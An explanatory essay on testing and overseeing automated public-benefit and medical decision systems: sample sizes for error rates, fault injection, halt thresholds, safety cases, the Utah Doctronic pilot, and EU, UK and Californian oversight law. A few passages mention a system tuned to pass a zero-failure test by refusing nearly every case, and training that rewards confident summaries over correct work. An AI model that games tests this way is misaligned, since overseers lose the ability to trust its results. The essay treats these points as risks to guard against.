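If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* decisions are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 5,000, the chance that 15,000 decisions are all correct is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower. Dividing 3 by the tolerated rate gives approximately the number of cases that must all be correct for the agency to be 95% confident that the system's error rate is no higher than that. For 99% confidence, the agency divides 4.6 by the rate instead, which gives 23,000 cases.

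Small tests miss rare faults more often than people expect. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gives the example of a fault that appears in 10% of runs. Five runs have only a 41% chance of revealing it.

The amount of testing needed grows quickly as harms get rarer. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers have at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker would need to test it for about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident.

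A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If the agency's true error rate were 1 in 10,000, half the tolerated rate, a sample of 15,000 decisions would be free of errors only 22% of the time. A design that produces 19.2 errors in 100,000 would pass about 6% of the time. If the agency decides on a larger sample in advance, it can allow for some errors.

| Errors allowed in the sample | Decisions to check |
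|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 38,800 |

The agency must not simply keep checking until the result looks good, because that gives a bad system repeated chances to pass.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that developers may also have tuned a system to pass the test. The agency's program could pass by declining nearly every case, so the test should also limit false blocks.

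### What the 15,000 cases assume

The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the system will face, that errors occur independently, that the checkers recognise every error, and that the system stays the same.

A change in the mix of cases can raise the error rate even if the program stays the same. Suppose the error rate is 1 in 10,000 for salaried claimants and 1 in 1,000 for seasonal workers. If 5% of claimants are seasonal workers, the overall rate is about 1 in 6,900, which meets the target. If a bad harvest increases their share to 20%, the rate rises to about 1 in 3,600 and the system misses the target.

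*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a correction that weights the results for each type of case by how common that type is in real use. This works only for types the agency has listed and tested often enough.

Errors also tend to cluster. If the 15,000 cases come from 50 employers and most errors begin with an employer's faulty file, the test is closer to a sample of 50 than of 15,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses what a tester can claim about reliability when results may depend on each other. Under some of its starting assumptions, no number of successful tests gives any confidence in the claim.

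The checkers have to be more reliable than the system. If they make a mistake in one case in 100, they will wrongly dispute about 150 of the 15,000 decisions and may also overlook real errors. A second team should settle each dispute from the original records and recheck some of the undisputed cases.

When developers change the program, the old test result proves nothing about the new version. The agency can reuse the same cases to look for new errors, but if developers have already used those cases to correct the program, the agency needs new cases to estimate the error rate.

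Aviation has a similar problem, because test flights are a tiny fraction of the flights an aircraft type will make. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of 1,000 test flights for a type that may eventually make 100 million or more. Regulators can first require enough confidence to fly a small fleet for six months, then use those flights as evidence for a larger fleet. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also counts evidence from before the test, such as how often similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of safety faults.

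The agency could start with 3,000 decisions and check every one before it takes effect. If it finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the next 3,000 decisions should contain no more than about three errors on average. This does not meet the annual target, but it limits the risk while the agency collects more evidence.

### The test programme

The agency needs several tests because each misses different errors.

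| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past decisions | The error rate on known cases | New types of case |
| Breaking each safeguard on purpose | Whether the rest of the system responds safely | Faults nobody thought to try |
| Planting errors in live use | The catch rate for known kinds of error | Kinds of error nobody planted |
| Auditing accepted decisions at random | The error rate in current use | Most rare errors, for months |
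| Counting successful appeals | Errors that claimants noticed and could contest | Errors affecting people who did not appeal |

For the replay, experienced staff should decide the past cases again without seeing the original decisions. If the agency treated its old decisions as correct, a new program would score well by repeating the mistakes in them. Michigan's averaged wages, for example, would have counted as correct.

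Fault injection means deliberately breaking parts of a system to test it. The agency could do this in a copy of the system that cannot send demands, by cutting off the payroll feed, supplying last year's file, or changing weekly wages to monthly ones without changing the label. It should also make each safeguard crash, respond too late, or approve everything.

A safeguard that silently approves everything is especially dangerous because the system appears to work normally. If the recalculation failed this way, errors would rise from 19 to 96 a year, even if the other safeguards were independent. The agency can detect such a failure by sending each safeguard, every hour, an invented case that it should always block. At Citigroup, a control on duplicate orders was off for four months before an accident revealed it. An hourly test could have found the problem the same day.

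When the agency plants errors in the live system, as described earlier, it should record which safeguards miss each one. Two safeguards that repeatedly miss the same errors probably share a weakness.

The random audit covers decisions that passed every safeguard. If staff check 300 a week, they will check about 15,600 in a year. That is enough to support the 1 in 5,000 claim, provided they find no errors and the system has not changed. At 10.8 minutes per case, the audit would take 54 hours a week.

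Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose 100 salaried claimants and 100 seasonal workers receive wrong demands, and 40 of the salaried claimants appeal but only 10 of the seasonal workers do. The appeals would make errors look four times as common among salaried claimants. A fall in appeals could mean that the agency is making fewer errors, or that its letters are going to old addresses. Appeals are more useful for finding new kinds of error, which the agency can plant and count in audits.

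Testing has to continue because a system can gradually become less safe. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a system can pass one-off tests and still fail over longer use, especially if it stores information that affects later decisions. If an AI system stores information from earlier cases, the agency should therefore test it on long sequences of cases as well as single ones.

### When the system should halt itself

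The agency should set its halt thresholds before launch and have a separate program enforce them. Otherwise, managers may explain away a bad result because stopping would be expensive. The thresholds given here are examples, and the agency would have to adjust them to its own records.

| Signal | Expected value | Halt new demands at |
|---|---|---|
| An hourly test case that a safeguard must block | Blocked | One failure |
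| Demands issued in a week | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| Share of cases declined in a day | 20% | Below 10% or above 40% |
| Confirmed errors in the weekly audit of 300 decisions | 0.06 | 2 |

The share of declined cases needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. A sudden drop may mean the program has started giving every case the same high confidence score.

The audit threshold balances false alarms against delay. If the system exactly meets its target, the audit will find at least one error in about 6% of weeks, or about three times a year. Halting the system each time would cause frequent stoppages, so the agency should only investigate when the audit finds a single error. Two errors in the same week would occur by chance about once in 11 years.

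If a faulty update made 5% of decisions wrong, the audit would find about 15 errors in the first week. But if the shared cause left 118 errors a year, the audit would find two in only about 5% of weeks. The halt would then come after about 20 weeks on average, and the agency would make around 45 wrong decisions in that time. A second threshold, on the total number of errors found over several months, would help detect this slower problem.

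A halt should stop new demands and deductions but leave benefit payments running. Before restarting, the agency must find the cause, correct the affected decisions and repeat the tests that any change to the system could affect.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start the safety case during development and update it until the system is retired.

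The agency's main claim would be that no more than 20 wrong decisions a year take effect. It would support this with narrower claims and say what would disprove each one.

| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate is below 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 audited decisions without an error | A later audit that shows a higher rate |
| No known cause defeats every safeguard | Planted errors and a list of shared data sources | An error type that passes all four |
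| The system detects a failed safeguard within an hour | Fault injection and hourly test cases | A failure that lasts longer |
| A halt does not interrupt benefits | A rehearsal with a full day's cases | A payment that depends on the halted program |

A safety case can mislead even if every fact in it is true. It may multiply catch rates without showing that the safeguards are independent, cite tests of an older version, or leave out unfavourable results. People who want to launch the system may also look only for evidence that supports launching it. The agency should therefore pay a separate team to try to disprove the claims, and publish its findings.

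Readers can also mistake an audit of a company's procedures for proof that its product is safe. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how Waymo manages and assesses the safety case for its driverless cars. The auditors examined policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a disciplined process, but it does not measure how often the cars crash.

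TÜV SÜD also audited the remote workers who assist the cars, including their training, and visited the site for several days. A month later, San Francisco's power cut produced more requests for help than the remote workers could promptly answer. Waymo's announcement mentions no test in which much of the fleet requested it at once.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

A 2026 pilot in Utah shows how hard it is to collect enough evidence before letting an AI system work without prior review. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) excludes controlled substances and requires several automatic checks. For example, the program compares a photograph of the patient's medicine label with a prescription database, and refers the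 case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

The agreement requires a physician to approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. Fortune (2026) instead describes the requirement as 250 renewals for each category of medicine. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians will review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they are sent.

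Even if the first 250 cases contained no errors, they would show only that the error rate was probably below 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 wrong renewals. If all 1,250 cases contained no errors, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 48 wrong renewals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians may be wrong or too cautious when they disagree, so the remaining 9% is not an error rate. They can also miss errors if they trust the program too readily. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

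The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The state's *Regulatory Relief Process* partly addresses this by asking companies to compare the rate of disagreement between AI and physicians with the rate between physicians. If two physicians disagree on 8% of the same cases, a 9% disagreement with the AI is unremarkable. If they disagree on only 1%, the 9% needs an explanation. Neither comparison would reveal a mistake that the AI and the physicians both make.

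After about three months, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but considered it too early for firm conclusions. Because a clinician still had to authorise every renewal, the absence of reported incidents is little evidence of how the program would perform alone. Some incidents may also go unreported because patients don't connect a later health problem with a renewal. When the state's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed to the physician's review of every refill. That review is a reason to let the first phase continue, but it doesn't show that the program is ready for the next one.

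Doctronic could test the program more directly with invented patients whose renewals would be dangerous, such as someone who has started a second medicine that interacts with the first. If the program were given 3,000 such cases and refused or referred them all, it would probably miss fewer than one in 1,000 dangers of the kinds tested. Physicians would still need to audit real renewals for dangers that the test did not include.

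## Deciding where a person is still needed

Even if an automated system passes every test, its safeguards only apply rules that somebody has already written. People are still needed to judge cases that nobody foresaw, hear from those affected by a decision, decide what the rules should be, and answer for the result.

| Job | Who should do it | Information needed | Time needed | Authority needed |
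|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an unforeseen case | An experienced caseworker | The original records and facts missing from the file | Hours, with collection on hold | To depart from the usual rule |
| Hear the affected person | An officer who took no part in the decision | The person's account and the evidence against them | A conversation, and weeks for the person to find documents | To cancel the decision |
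| Decide what the rule should be | Legislators or senior officials | Error rates, costs and who bears them | Weeks, before the rule takes effect | To change the rule or withdraw the system |
| Answer for the result | A named senior official | Test results, incidents and open warnings | Regular hours to examine them | To halt the system and pay for corrections |

Suppose a claimant at the benefits agency receives six weeks of back pay in one week after a dispute with her employer. Every record is correct, but the rule counts income in the week it arrives, so the program calculates a large overpayment. The people who wrote the rule never considered back pay, so a person has to decide what is fair. Crootof and colleagues warn against making too many individual exceptions, because an agency that adjusts every case stops treating similar people alike. The caseworker should record each exception,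 and the agency should write a new rule if the same situation keeps coming up.

People disagree about why a hearing needs a person. Under the stronger view that Crootof and colleagues describe, a person's involvement shows respect in itself. Under the weaker view, it matters because the person can consider individual circumstances and let the claimant contest the decision. A reviewer who never changes anything might satisfy the stronger view but would serve no purpose under the weaker one.

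Choosing a rule means deciding whose losses matter and how much. The agency made such a choice when it decided to tolerate 20 wrong demands a year, and no test can show that 20 is the right number.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The Act would therefore cover an AI version of the repayment program.

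The Act's order of preference resembles the one in machinery safety. Under *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, the system's provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add suitable controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A threshold could be one wrong decision in 5,000.

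The European Commission's *Article 15*, in a copy from April 2026, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but are not required to.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and halt it in a safe state. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That list does not mention time for oversight, though "support" could include it.

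Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, a small team that investigates alarms, audits samples and can halt the system might be enough. No court has tested this reading, because the duty does not apply yet.

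The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An agency that launched an AI repayment system in 2026 and left its design alone could run it until August 2030 without meeting these duties.

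### Data protection and medical care

The AI Act may not cover a program that only applies rules written by people, such as Robodebt's income averaging. Data protection law still applies if the program processes personal data.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may use them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

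An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by adding a person at the end of the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). One would have let companies rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even when a person could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to that article. The wider package was still under negotiation in May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the Parliament and the Council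 adopt a change.

Britain loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by machine alone, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer who approves everything unread should not count.

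California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must judge medical necessity after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The Act sets no minimum time for this review.

| Law | Can good design satisfy it without a reviewer? |
|---|---|
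| AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, though people must still manage the risks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, but overseers need not approve each decision, except for biometric matches |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, but in contract and consent cases a person can act afterwards, on request |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No, but a person can usually act afterwards, on request |
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Not for a denial, but software may approve care |

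California's law fits the earlier design in which software can approve claims but cannot refuse them. The other laws give designers more freedom because they mostly require a person who can step in.

### What an overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four necessary conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role.

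Staff who are formally allowed to overrule a system may be unable to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and too little training. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

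Intentions matter because a reviewer may share the organisation's bias. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. More time or a better screen would not have changed these reviewers' aims.

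The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it decided alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It also argues that oversight cannot compensate for a system's defects, and that authorities should prohibit unlawful systems outright. Its four conditions are a useful checklist, but the EDPS does not measure how many errors reviewers catch when they meet all four.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill to do it

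In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should redesign AI agents around the people who supervise them. Agents are flexible, so nobody can list all their possible failures in advance, and checking only the finished work misses some errors. Somebody therefore has to supervise an agent while it works. But supervisors lose skills they don't use, as Bainbridge warned, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that supervisors also think less critically.

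Bad supervision could also make the agent worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve any work with a confident summary, training may reward confident summaries over correct work. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, not an observation.

Their remedies include the following:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
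- The agent presents related actions together, so that users can judge them as a whole.
- The organisation plants errors, and gives reviewers who miss them a break or more training.
- Reviewers rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Nobody reviews work from which they benefit.

These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

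One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. Another objection is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' preferences can reward the wrong behaviour.

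The case for skill decay is plausible but incomplete. Some of the evidence is self-reported, and some comes from other tasks, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper also doesn't test whether its remedies, used together, help people catch a larger share of errors. Feedback seemed to help in the programming experiment described earlier, but participants still missed about half of the silent defects.

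Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining human review with automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval. The remaining disagreement is about how much designers should expect a reviewer to reduce risk, and the tests so far support expecting only a small reduction.

Even if nobody reviews routine decisions, caseworkers still need practice deciding ordinary cases, because without it they may be unable to judge difficult ones. The agency's weekly audit can give them this practice, since it has them decide cases from the original records without seeing the program's answer.

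### Blame, deterrence and democracy

Critics of nominal review argue that it mainly creates moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for a system's failures. Crootof and colleagues note that American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots.

Comparing a reviewer's workload with the time needed for each check can show whether it would be fair to blame the reviewer for a missed error. If one caseworker must approve all of the agency's 400 decisions in a seven-hour day, each decision gets about 63 seconds. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes when they caught a defect, and at that pace the caseworker could check only 39 decisions. Whoever set the workload is more responsible for a missed error than the caseworker. The EDPS likewise wants investigators to ask why a system produced more alerts than its operator could manage, as well as why the operator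 missed one.

Others would keep human review even if it catches few errors, partly for deterrence. Managers may act more carefully if they know an official could refuse to sign or later testify about what happened. Catch rates do not measure this benefit, and it is hard to measure at all because nobody can count the bad decisions managers never attempted.

Review also slows a system down. A real requirement to investigate each case by hand, as Australia did before Robodebt, would have prevented most of the harm. But according to the EDPS, many Robodebt staff processed notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. A limit on the number of notices per week would have slowed the scheme more reliably, although a reviewer, unlike a limit, could also have objected that the scheme was unlawful.

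The democratic argument is that public trust should not depend on assuming that officials, or their software, are competent and well-meaning. The EDPS describes a proposal that the legal scholar Johann Laux calls "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would have to justify each system in writing and publish tests of their human oversight. Overseers would have narrow mandates and limited terms, and would decide in groups. People could challenge the results in court. Laux concedes that this would not remove all risk from AI, and the EDPS cites research suggesting that it may fail where an organisation's norms are biased.

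These arguments are much stronger for a tribunal or an independent auditor than for a clerk with 63 seconds per file. A clerk whose manager sets the targets cannot easily refuse, and can tell a court very little about any one case. An agency that wants deterrence and public accountability should therefore move people from routine approval into roles where they have independence and time.

### Assigning people to the work that remains

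The agency could spend fewer hours on more demanding work instead of spending 18,000 hours a year reviewing every decision. The figures below show this, using assumed numbers of appeals, hard cases and rule changes.

| Work | Cases a year | Time per case | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 3,000 | 1 hour | 3,000 |
| Rare hard cases | 1,000 | 2 hours | 2,000 |
| Random audit | 15,600 | 10.8 minutes | 2,800 |
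| Rule changes | 10 | 40 hours | 400 |
| Total | | | 8,200 |

This is about five full-time staff instead of eleven, and each appeal gets more than five times as long as a routine review. The total leaves out the work of releasing correct decisions that the automatic checks have blocked. The agency could assign its staff as follows:

1. Write down the purpose of each human role and any law that requires it. If a role exists only to catch errors, measure its catch rate before relying on it.
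2. Make appeals easy to start. Each demand should state the records and the rule behind it and explain how to object, and collection should wait until the appeal ends. An officer who did not work on the case reads the claimant's account and the original records, and writes down an answer before looking at the program's reasoning. The officer can cancel the debt.
3. Use each successful appeal to find similar errors. If an employer's file put one worker's wages under another's name, staff should check everyone in that file and correct the other demands without waiting for more appeals.
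4. Send caseworkers only the hard cases that remain unclear after the program has asked for new evidence, or that match no type the agency has tested. They need the power to make an exception and must record why. A third similar exception goes to the people who set the rules.
5. Give the audit to a team that does not answer to the program's managers. Its members decide random cases without seeing the program's answers, rotate regularly and publish the error rate.
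6. Have a panel approve changes to rules and thresholds before they take effect. It should include benefits lawyers, caseworkers and representatives of claimants, and should publish its reasons. Changes that alter people's legal rights belong with the legislature.
7. Name one senior official who answers for the system. That official receives the audit results directly and can halt new demands without asking the managers who depend on them.
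8. Test the people as well as the program. Plant appeals that ought to succeed, and count how many the officers uphold. If they wrongly reject 30 out of 100, look for the cause in their workload, information and instructions before blaming the officers.
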